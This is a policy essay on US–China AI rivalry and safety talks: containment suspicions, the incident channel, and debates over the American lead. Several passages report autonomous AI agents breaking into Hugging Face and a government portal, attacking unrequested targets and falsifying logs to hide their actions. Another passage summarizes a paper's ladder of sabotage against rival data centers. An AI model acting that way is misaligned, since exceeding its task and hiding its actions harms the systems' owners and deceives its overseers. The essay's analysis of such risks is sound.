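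The *Global Times*, a tabloid under the Communist Party's *People's Daily*, was much blunter. Its editorial accused Amodei of wanting to "strangle" China's AI development to widen the gap, and only then negotiate a slowdown with Beijing, according to La Opinión's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE.UU* (2026). It attributed three measures to this agenda: a ban on sales of powerful chips and chip-making machinery, action against distillation (training a model on the answers of a more advanced one), and tighter security around model weights (the parameters a model learns in training). NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* quotes the editorial as saying the real aim was to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology".

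The order of events matters most in this accusation. Suppose that American companies are six months ahead and chip controls stretch the lead to eighteen months. If both countries then agree to work at half speed, the terms are equal, but Chinese companies would need three years to reach the level American companies have already reached. Equal restraint preserves the lead that exists when the two sides sign. A government seeking lasting superiority would want this sequence, but someone who feared a catastrophe and distrusted China might propose it too.

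Two days after Guo's first reply, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), in the *Global Times*, reported that Chinese experts saw no real difference between the Americans who wanted to slow down and those who refused. The experts thought both camps wanted to contain China and preserve American technological hegemony, out of anxiety as China closed the gap. One could infer that Washington entered the 2026 talks because it was afraid of falling behind, but the experts were discussing the slowdown debate, not the talks. The inference also fits poorly with Trump's repeated claims of a large lead, unless he doesn't believe them.

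A commentary hosted by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (Tsinghua CISS) offers a more detached version, treating the assessment of AI risk as "strategic gamesmanship". It argues that when Americans stress "existential risks" from "frontier models", they make their own technology companies both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. It likewise describes China's slogan that AI safety is a global public good as a narrative that challenges Western dominance. If both governments describe the danger in ways that suit them, agreeing on a joint list of catastrophic risks would itself take hard bargaining.

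### Western critics of the race

Some of the strongest support for Chinese suspicion comes from Western researchers. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who works on AI governance at Cambridge, concluded that the story of China racing to build superintelligence and turn it into lasting geopolitical dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote that line in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* and broadly agree. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they think that China, at least in public, neither talks nor behaves as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first.

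*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a Transformer article by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, gives the evidence. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national strategy, is about spreading AI through industry and does not mention superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches capable people at most mental work. The five-year plan of March 2026 includes only a cautious phrase about exploring paths to general AI. Beijing has also made no concerted effort to centralize the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI would need. However, the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have said that they want to build AGI, so the critics' case is stronger about the Chinese government than about Chinese industry. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) includes a passage arguing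 that the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

The critics also ask who gains from describing AI as a race. In 2024, opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models warned, on a website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". David Sacks, later one of the AI Action Plan's signatories, defended Trump's repeal of Biden's AI order by arguing that the order had hamstrung American companies regardless of whether China would do the same to its own. Chinese officials can infer that if Americans reject safety rules at home because the rules would help China, they presumably believe that safety rules slow down whoever follows them. American opponents of regulation have thus supplied the second step of the containment argument.

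Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote on X that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard", according to Transformer. The same article cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that he would lead possible official talks with China. If American leadership is itself a safety measure, then so is anything that holds China back, and a Chinese negotiator would have trouble telling safety measures from competitive ones. Boris Babic and Brian Wong made a similar complaint in Fortune (2026) about Amodei, who stressed safety at home while arguing abroad that export controls were essential to slow China's development.

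The suspicion predates Trump. Axios wrote in January 2025 that Biden's senior officials had talked publicly about ethics, jobs and misinformation but told its reporters privately that every move was calculated "to keep China from beating us to the AI punch". If a later, less competitive president made an offer, Chinese officials would still remember this.

Race framing may also be self-fulfilling. Rendall and colleagues think China may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold, even if it is not racing now. Other critics doubt that winning would bring a lasting advantage. Writers for Lawfare argued in 2026 that AI knowledge leaks because competitors quickly copy and distill it, and the subtitle of Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* says neither country can achieve "true tech dominance". Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, grants that the competition is real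 but warns that a strategy based on an incomplete understanding of it could produce outcomes worse than the threat. If these critics are right, the United States is weakening its offers to pursue a position it could not hold.

### Why a bid for dominance may invite sabotage

A race could also give each side reason to attack the other's AI projects. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions behind an American race to superintelligence make the race self-defeating. If superintelligence brings a decisive military advantage, and if states put their survival first, then a race raises the risk of great-power war and of humans losing control of the systems, and it endangers liberal democracy.

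Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) examined how rivals might respond to a bid for AI dominance in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They do not oppose American power. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had chaired a national commission that called for much more military spending on AI, and Alexandr Wang had earlier that year run a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

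Hendrycks and colleagues argue that one country's all-out project to build superintelligence threatens its rivals. If that country loses control of the system, its rivals are in danger along with everyone else. If it keeps control, it may be able to dictate terms to them. Either way, the rivals have reason to disable the project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and colleagues call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and think it already describes relations between the AI powers.

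"Superintelligence Strategy" describes how a rival could escalate, beginning with spying and moving on to covert sabotage, such as using insiders to tamper with training data. The rival could then launch open cyberattacks on a data center's cooling or power supply and, in the last resort, strike the building with missiles. Defense is difficult because nobody can currently protect data centers above ground from hypersonic missiles, and putting them deep underground would make construction take three to five times as long. As a precedent, the paper notes that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, an episode that will be familiar in Beijing.

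This makes some safety offers look more dangerous. Foreign inspectors who checked what a data center was doing would also learn how to damage it. Training runs are hard to predict even when nobody interferes, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, so a saboteur can pass off damage as an ordinary fault. A government that used the incident channel to warn its rival of a malfunctioning system might therefore be reporting damage the rival had caused.

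Yet the paper does not support the conclusion that the dominance goal defeats any offer. It rejects a voluntary moratorium because militaries want the capabilities it would forbid and nobody could verify compliance. But it expects the threat of sabotage to give each state leverage to demand inspections, and it recommends formal understandings not to fortify data centers. In its view, two governments that distrust each other can still make agreements out of fear. The paper warns against a "strategic monopoly", in which one country's AI puts all its rivals at its mercy. That is narrower than the dominance sought in the AI Action Plan, and the paper favors competition in chip manufacturing and military adoption. American leadership in AI exports would give China little reason to attack a data center. Trump's talk of winning superintelligence with no second place might give it more reason, if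 Chinese officials thought he meant it literally.

### How far the argument goes

The containment argument is strongest against a slowdown, because that would reduce what China can build. Its second step fails for some other proposals, such as a promise to warn China of a runaway model. That promise would not slow any Chinese company, and Beijing could hardly call it containment unless the warnings came with demands. At most, the argument defeats offers that would restrain China's development, which are also the offers that would do most to slow dangerous work.

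Qi's experts also make the suspicion very hard to disprove. If Americans are containing China whether they want to slow down or refuse to, then no American position on slowing down could count as evidence of good faith. In terms of the worked example, the experts' estimate of American honesty would not change. Some people may reason this way, but it doesn't help a Chinese official decide which offers to accept.

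China also wants to lead. In 2017 its State Council set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, and Mint's report describes a government that sees AI as a way to strengthen the country's global power. If ambition discredits a proposal, it also discredits China's, since removing technology barriers would give China chips it cannot now buy. The Chinese phrase "a world leader" leaves room for others and the American "unchallenged" does not, but American officials are unlikely to find that reassuring. Beijing has no standing to treat ambition as disqualifying, but that does not make the American offer more believable, and agreement may be harder when both governments are suspicious than when only one is.

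The clearest evidence against the argument is that China agreed to talks while the United States was still seeking dominance. Days after the *Global Times* editorial, the two governments agreed to set up the incident channel. Chinese leaders evidently did not think that American ambition ruled out every arrangement, but they could have agreed without trusting Washington. On the figures used earlier, an offer that limited China's loss from being cheated required an estimate of American honesty of only about 0.17, so China would still accept it if its estimate had fallen to 0.18. Beijing may also have had reasons unrelated to AI, since a summit was under way and trade was on the agenda.

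Chinese analysts may pay more attention to US conduct than to slogans. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China under certain conditions, and they take this as a sign that Washington has not consistently adopted a racing posture. But a Chinese analyst could also see the sales as another route to dominance. David Sacks has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to make its own, and he has defined winning as a world that runs on American technology.

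There is little direct evidence of how Chinese experts read the AI Action Plan. The *Global Times* is a poor guide to what negotiators think, and Beijing has reason to accuse Washington of containment whether or not it believes the charge, because it wants the chip controls lifted. The most direct account involves Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, who was in Shanghai for the AI conference when the plan came out. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at one meeting there said the plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

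That complaint comes from one unnamed person, reported secondhand, more than a year before the two governments agreed on the incident channel. The participant worried that the American plan had helped opponents of guardrails in the debate inside China, which is a different complaint from the charge of containment. This could hurt an offer even if every official in Beijing thought it sincere, because fewer of them would be in a position to argue for accepting it.

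## The case that catastrophic risks can be kept separate

On November 20, 2026, the day after Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, CNBC asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent how the United States could work with China to limit AI in major military actions and still win the AI race. Bessent replied that these were "two very different" matters, as Frudd (2026) reported for the Epoch Times. He said the United States was ahead in the race and had to stay ahead. He also said Trump and Xi had just agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, and that this rule had "nothing to do with competition". *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report in the Straits Times, adds that he thought the competition would not affect the rule.

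According to the containment argument, American safety proposals are moves in the AI race. Bessent replied that some subjects lie outside the race, but in the same answer he said that any AI-based attack came from Chinese models and that the best defense was for American labs to stay at the frontier. He therefore treated the American lead as a safety measure against cyberattacks and kept only the military rule separate from the race.

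His claim about Chinese models was also wrong. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that nearly 700 autonomous agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) built with OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. These incidents help the case for a carve-out, because China has as much reason to want warnings about American systems as the United States has to want them about Chinese ones.

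### Why each side would keep its word

The argument starts from the premise that some outcomes are bad for both countries, whichever one leads in AI. In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, endorsed one such claim when they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). The next day Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". The two statements are consistent if a country can win the AI race and still be harmed by a disaster that AI sets off, such as a nuclear war.

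Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, makes a similar point about biology. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026), she warns that AI could give small groups or even individuals abilities that only advanced state laboratories once had, and argues that neither country benefits from that future. A pathogen could still spread to the country that leads in AI.

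If a disaster would hurt both countries, each has a selfish reason to help prevent it. Suppose a model escapes from an American laboratory and spreads through computers in both countries. If Washington warned China, Chinese engineers could clean up their machines, which would reduce the damage inside the United States by 5 units. The warning would also embarrass Washington and give away secrets, a loss of 2 units. Washington would therefore gain 3 units by sending it, even if it wished China ill and expected no warnings in return. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why China would not need to trust American intentions in this case, unlike in the earlier example of mutual restraint.

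The result changes if the model damages only Chinese computers. Washington still loses 2 by sending the warning and now gains nothing directly, so a selfish government would send it only to keep Chinese warnings coming. That can be reason enough if each country expects to need warnings about as often as it gives them and gains 5 from each one it receives, because both then do better by keeping the arrangement going. But each must also expect the arrangement to last, which takes some trust, though much less than confidence in the other's goodwill. The mutual-interest argument is therefore strongest for dangers that spread across borders, and some of the incidents that a channel would cover may not.

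According to China Daily, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, believes that reducing shared risks does not require broad trust, strategic alignment or compromise on national interests, and that the two countries can keep competing vigorously. An adviser to the George H. W. Bush Foundation for US–China Relations, whom the newspaper identifies as Teng, told it that cooperation of this kind "is not a concession; it is responsible self-protection".

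All of this assumes that both governments really fear the same things. Documents written for Chinese developers are better evidence of China's fears than diplomats' statements, since diplomats have reasons to sound concerned. According to *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, an Indian Express interview with the technology analyst Poe Zhao, version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework names models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. American AI companies worry about the same behavior. The framework is non-binding guidance, so it is stronger evidence that Chinese officials recognize the danger than of what they would give up to avoid it.

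### What supporters would put in a narrow agreement

American officials have mostly described the shared danger as coming from third parties, so neither government has to admit that it is the problem. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Bessent said that the two governments would set up a protocol to make sure "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), by three researchers at Fudan University's AI governance center, observes that this turned attention away from direct rivalry between the two states and toward a threat both could accept.

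The list has since grown. By late September Bessent was also talking about autonomous agents that nobody can control, according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that in a speech on November 10 he added the exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release. He said the talks, which Washington calls the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue (SI Dialogue), should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also wanted "no illusions" about the differences between the countries.

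MacCarthy and Schonander's (2026) Brookings commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, draws the boundary most explicitly. It proposes a modest exchange of technical practices on cybersecurity, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems, without negotiating anything like an arms control treaty. It would leave out export controls, policy on open-source models and China's access to American models. The administration seems to agree about export controls, since Khaama Press' *US Proposes AI Security Hotline With China Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit* reports that Trade Representative Jamieson Greer excluded chip controls from the proposed talks.

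Supporters disagree about where to draw the line. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) proposes starting with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, though MacCarthy and Schonander would exclude them. It also notes that Beijing values these models partly because they blunt American export controls, while American officials worry that Chinese leadership in them weakens those controls, so either government may be tempted to use safety standards against the other. That makes open-weight models a hard place to start if the aim is to avoid the competition. The argument for starting there anyway is that no government can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it.

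The American researchers VOA interviewed had more specific ideas for the incident channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an autonomous agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely reason to send a notice. Chan expected the two sides to concentrate on accidents that badly hurt people or the economy, such as an AI system knocking a hospital's computers offline. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks and wanted any incident involving nuclear command to reach both leaders quickly.

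Chinese scholars have proposed at least as much. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian argues that misuse by non-state actors offers the clearest opportunity for early progress. She suggests that the two governments identify protected categories of critical infrastructure and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of AI-enabled cyber activities that both consider unacceptable. To address malfunctions, she proposes that a joint technical group meet regularly to discuss testing and incident reporting. She would start crisis communication with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies, because neither government yet has the expertise for anything more elaborate.

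Her colleague Sun Chenghao argues in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026) that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command is unrealistic. He would build on the principle that humans must control nuclear weapons, which Xi and Biden agreed on in 2024, by persuading other nuclear powers to adopt it and perhaps extending it to other strategic systems. Experts could also break nuclear decision-making into steps and look for the risks in each, which would help the governments agree on red lines. Outside the military field, Sun wants the two countries to develop common ways of classifying and assessing cross-border AI risks, which he thinks may help turn them from technological competitors into "co-risk bearers".

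These proposals overlap enough to fill an agenda, but the Chinese authors are less willing than the Americans to set aside the chip dispute. The Fudan researchers call it the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI talks. Xiao thinks official progress depends on a minimum of mutual confidence, and asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, wants a broader discussion. "We should not only guard against risks", he said in October, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026), and he proposed joint work on global rules and standards.

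Washington did not meet Xiao's condition in November. On the 16th, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centers. Xi met Trump anyway and, by Bessent's account, agreed to the rule on military AI. This is some evidence that Beijing will separate the subjects when it has to, although a spoken understanding required little of either leader.

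The separation is weaker inside the American government, where one official is in charge of both subjects. Bessent handles the AI talks with Vice Premier He Lifeng, and he told CNBC that his department and the National Security Council had drafted the new limits on remote access, according to Infobae's *Donald Trump y Xi Jinping acordaron mantener el control humano* (2026). He could promise China with more authority than most officials that the two subjects would stay separate, but he is also unusually well placed to trade one against the other.

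### An agreement that costs nothing

Critics can object that a carve-out is easy to keep because it only restates what both governments would do anyway. The military rule is open to this objection. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has said how the rule works, what counts as a "major" decision or how anyone would check compliance. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the rule does not appear in any written statement from the meeting. Neither government has said it wants to let software start a war. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones, and nothing in the rule as Bessent describes it would obviously restrict that.

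One reply is that governments may act differently in a war than in peacetime. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its adversaries. Without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, he said, commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. A limit that requires no sacrifice today might therefore matter a good deal when waiting for a human seems dangerous. But this reply depends on clear limits, and Trump and Xi have not published any.

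The more general reply is that even an agreement that changes neither side's intentions can stop each from misreading the other. Xiao Qian worries that an erroneous warning or an unintended cyber action by an AI system could look like a deliberate attack, and that governments might have little time to tell the difference. Simply saying it was an accident would not help much, because an attacker would say the same. A prompt warning with technical details would be better evidence, because the details would help the victim stop the damage.

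Suppose Chinese engineers find an American AI agent in the control system of a power grid, and Beijing thinks an accident and an attack equally likely. Without a channel, Washington would probably keep quiet in either case, so Beijing would learn nothing from its silence. Now suppose there is a channel, and Washington would send a detailed warning with probability 0.8 after an accident but only 0.1 during an attack. By Bayes' rule, Beijing's estimate of the probability of an attack would fall from 0.5 to about 0.11 if it received a warning, and rise to about 0.82 if it did not.

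An agreement that is easy to sign can still change what each side infers in a crisis, including what it infers from silence. That creates a danger, since the American government might say nothing after an accident simply because it had not heard about it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face falsified logs to try to hide their actions, so even the company responsible may be slow to find out. Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Without such rules, a channel between the governments could make an innocent silence look like guilt. The rules would also answer the original objection, because a government that imposed new reporting duties on its companies would be changing its behavior.

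Some supporters accept that the first agreement will contain little and hope later ones will do more. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* recommends a working group that starts with undemanding information sharing and "ratchets up" into genuine cooperation. The record so far is discouraging. The two governments held an official dialogue on AI in May 2024 and reached the agreement on human control of nuclear weapons that November. But as Xiao noted, by September 2026 they had not held a second dialogue, more than two years after the first. Small steps do not seem to lead to larger ones unless someone in power wants them to, but they may still be worth taking to make each side less likely to misread the other.

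### When losing the race counts as the catastrophe

The mutual-interest argument depends on both governments considering a catastrophe worse than coming second. Bessent may not. In June he called China's getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he went further, saying that if China were to pull away on AI, "then nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race*, 2026), which, taken literally, includes pandemics.

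Such a belief changes how much danger a government should accept. Suppose it can raise its chance of winning the race by 5 percentage points by skipping a safety precaution. If it thinks losing is a tenth as bad as a catastrophe, it should skip the precaution only if doing so adds less than half a point to the chance of catastrophe. If it thinks losing is just as bad, it should accept an increase of up to 5 points. Two governments that both reason this way might sincerely fear a catastrophe and still take risks that make one more likely.

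Supporters of a carve-out can reply that this is why the agreement should be narrow. Staying silent about an escaped model does little to help a country win the race, so even a government obsessed with winning has almost no reason to accept the added danger. A country also gains little by letting terrorists get tools for making pathogens. An accident could even make a country lose its lead, since a laboratory that lost control of a model would probably do much of the damage at home. The objection is much stronger against a pause in training, which a government might think would make it lose the race.

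The reply is convincing for simple warnings but less so for detailed ones, because a full report reveals what a model can do and how it got out. In the example of the escaped model, Washington lost 2 by sending the warning and avoided a loss of 5. A government that thought a small lead decisive might value the same secrets at 6, and it would then keep quiet even while the damage spread at home. The race can thus affect what each side is willing to say through the channel, even if the agreement never mentions competition.

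When Trump agreed to the incident channel in September, he also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' report on Bessent's speech. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the summit's limited results may be close to the most the relationship currently allows. He sees some value in talks that help both governments understand the dangers and build confidence, but he notes that China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. Bessent's willingness to talk may depend on the American lead. In May, according to researchers at Fudan University, he said the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead".

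## The case that the United States must stay ahead first

Bessent said in May that Washington could discuss AI with China because it was in the lead. During the Beijing summit he told CNBC that keeping the lead was "of utmost importance" and was the reason Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails, according to the Reuters report *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026). He did not think there would be talks if China led. He also said that American practices and values would go into the safeguards, and that Washington would then "roll those out to the world". Bessent thinks dominance makes an American offer possible, whereas in the containment argument it is the reason to disbelieve one.

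He could have meant that China would see no reason to bargain if it were ahead, or that Washington would refuse to negotiate from behind. Nobody can check either claim, because the United States has been ahead for as long as the two governments have discussed AI. China's interest also has a simpler explanation. Mythos, a powerful new model from Anthropic, had exposed major weaknesses in software, and banks were making urgent repairs. Chinese officials had reason to ask about the safeguards on such a model even if the United States could not pressure them. The American lead would still be the cause of their interest, but they would be asking about American conduct rather than accepting American rules.

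Supporters expect a lead to bring the United States bargaining power, control over the terms, and time. It would have bargaining power because it has things China wants, such as advanced chips, and because China would fear falling further behind if it refused a deal. Having the best models would give it control over the terms, since the country that first builds a dangerous capability can also write the first tests for it. Anthropic argues more broadly, in a policy paper on AI competition in 2028, that democracies must lead because the leaders can shape the technology's rules and norms. It also expects that a secure lead would make it easier to engage Chinese experts on safety.

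Time is the easiest of these benefits to quantify. An American company that is a year ahead can spend six months testing a model and still release it six months before a Chinese equivalent appears. If the company is only one month ahead, the same tests leave it five months behind, and its managers will be tempted to skip them.

### Amodei's plan to slow down and stay ahead

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), is the fullest argument for using a lead to buy time. The *Global Times* attacked it as a plan to strangle Chinese AI. Amodei gave two reasons for improving AI models more slowly. First, companies were increasingly using AI to build the next generation of AI, and he thought progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. Second, in the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that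 within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei thought calls to slow down in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now believes even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend.

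His plan has three steps, which he says companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each leading AI company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic has committed to this alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
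3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

China comes in mainly at the third step. According to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Amodei wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China" but that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world". He wanted democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible" and to prevent unauthorized distillation of their models, as NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reported. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds better protection against model theft. These measures were in addition to the controls on chips and chip-making machines.

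The chip controls and the slowdown belong to one plan. According to Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, Amodei accepts that the size of the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down on their own. Each month that chip controls add to the lead therefore gives American companies another month to work on safety without falling behind. The *Global Times* was roughly right that the plan is for Washington to widen the gap and then bargain from that position. It disagreed with Amodei mostly about the motive. The motives are hard to separate because Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain commercially if they could not copy its models.

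Anthropic held this view of chips well before the essay. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for the company, criticized the Biden administration for not acting decisively or quickly enough to extend the American lead, and the one point he wanted senators to remember concerned access to advanced chips. Amodei's view of slowing down seems to have changed more. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he called it "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down. By September he thought a coordinated slowdown could happen without the United States losing its lead.

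In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) restated the step on China as coordination on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He welcomed the incident channel but still rejected a halt because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also proposed American legislation that would include speed limits on AI systems improving themselves. Because such a law would slow American companies, it might do more than any statement to persuade Beijing that Americans feared the danger, and it would not require China to sign anything.

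### How long the lead is

A longer lead leaves more time for safety work, but estimates of the lead measure different things. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese AI about 6 to 7 months behind and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies could not follow American ones closely. Following includes distillation, reusing methods that American companies have already proved, reading their researchers' publications, and stealing secrets. The longer figure is less certain because it describes a situation nobody has observed.

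Other estimates compare computing power. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*, Anthropic's policy paper cites an analysis that put the total capacity of chips from Huawei, China's main rival to Nvidia, at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026, with a further fall projected. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post, gives the United States about ten times as much computing power as China. Both figures could be right, because the first compares two chipmakers while the second compares two countries, and Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips they have bought or rented.

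Each step up in ability takes several times more computing power than the last, as ChinaTalk notes. A tenfold advantage in computing power therefore does not make American models ten times better. If a step took ten times as much computing power, that advantage would put American models one step ahead. This is one reason the United States can have a huge lead in chips and a lead of a few months in models.

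The American position may be weaker still on price and market share. KPBS reports that Chinese models are often cheaper and by some measures just as capable, and NDTV reports that they could take customers from Anthropic and OpenAI. Trump's estimate of a ten-year lead has no comparable basis. Anthropic thinks Washington could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, but that is a policy goal, and the company warns that the chance to reach it may pass.

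### What the lead can buy

If China keeps its present pace whatever Americans do, American companies working at half speed lose half a month of their lead every month, so a lead of 6 to 7 months lasts 12 to 14 months. They make half as much progress in that time, which delays their next dangerous model by 6 to 7 months. At three-quarters speed the lead would last longer, but the total delay by the time it ran out would be the same. Americans cannot gain more time than their lead without falling behind China, and 6 to 7 months is well short of Amodei's year or two.

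ChinaTalk doubts that China would keep its pace if American companies held each new model back for six more months of testing. Chinese companies would have to wait six more months to learn from each model, so the gap might not shrink and could even grow. Restricting what American companies can use, such as their computing power, would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States would not necessarily need an agreement with China to regulate AI. Astral Codex Ten reaches a similar view by looking at computing power, estimating that the safety rules people actually propose would shift the race by perhaps 1 or 2%. Most people who want a complete pause want one that includes China.

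If this is right, Amodei's measures against distillation have a drawback that he may not have considered. Chinese companies that could not follow American ones would be further behind, but they would also be working independently, so an American delay would no longer slow them. The lead would be 13 to 14 months, and each month of delay would shorten it by a month. That would be just enough for one extra year, but two would require China to slow down too, which would make Amodei's third step necessary.

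### Offering little or nothing

Some Americans who want to stay ahead are less interested in the time a lead could give them. Trump has warned that rules could leave the country in "a deep second position". In September, KPBS reports, he described calls for his administration to slow AI as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. He was objecting to restraints on American companies, and he agreed to the incident channel with China the same month. But the same reasoning easily extends to agreements, because if any restraint risks second place, Washington should promise Beijing as little as it can.

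The case for offering China nothing rests partly on the size of the gap. If Beijing believes it can catch up, as McGuire said in remarks reported by VOA, it might use an agreement to gain time and keep its terms only until they became inconvenient. McGuire does not argue for offering nothing, and he sees some value in the talks.

The case also rests on distrust of Beijing. Harding (2026), in *Predictability Without Breakthrough*, an analysis of the May summit for the conservative Heritage Foundation, cites Chinese espionage, theft of intellectual property and the smuggling of American chips as reasons to doubt Beijing's promises, and expects no "grand bargains". He recommends that Washington presume against Chinese trade and investment proposals unless they clearly pose no risk to national security or a risk it can fully control, and he names AI among the sensitive sectors. He does not discuss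 the AI talks. Under the same presumption, Washington could probably still accept a channel for warnings, but it would find it much harder to accept an exchange of methods for testing frontier models.

Some evidence suggests that Chinese companies would exploit whatever Americans left open. In September the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract the abilities of American models, according to KPBS. China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and said many AI companies use distillation. Even if the agencies are right, the companies broke no agreement between the two governments. Their conduct is a good reason to withhold technical details, but a weaker reason to expect Beijing to break a promise to report accidents.

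Beijing could also use the talks to win chips. Harding worries that China might call American arms sales to Taiwan a breach of the "political consensus" reached at the summit, and Beijing could make the same complaint about new chip controls during an AI dialogue. Xiao Qian's request for no new technology restrictions just before a dialogue is a mild form of that complaint. If Washington wanted the talks badly enough, it might delay controls to protect them.

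So far this has not obviously happened. During the May summit, Reuters reported that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but Bessent said he knew nothing about it and that such decisions belonged to the Commerce Department. Beijing has avoided the H200 anyway to develop its own chip industry, according to NDTV. In November, Washington tightened its chip rules just before Trump met Xi.

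China's best means of pressing Washington over chips is its control of much of the supply of rare earths, which American manufacturers need for missiles and drones. The two countries have a truce that keeps these materials flowing in return for lower tariffs. Kyle Chan told NDTV that Washington must "tread carefully" for this reason, and that American data centers also depend on Chinese components. This leverage has little to do with AI safety, so Beijing would keep all of it even if Washington refused to discuss AI risk.

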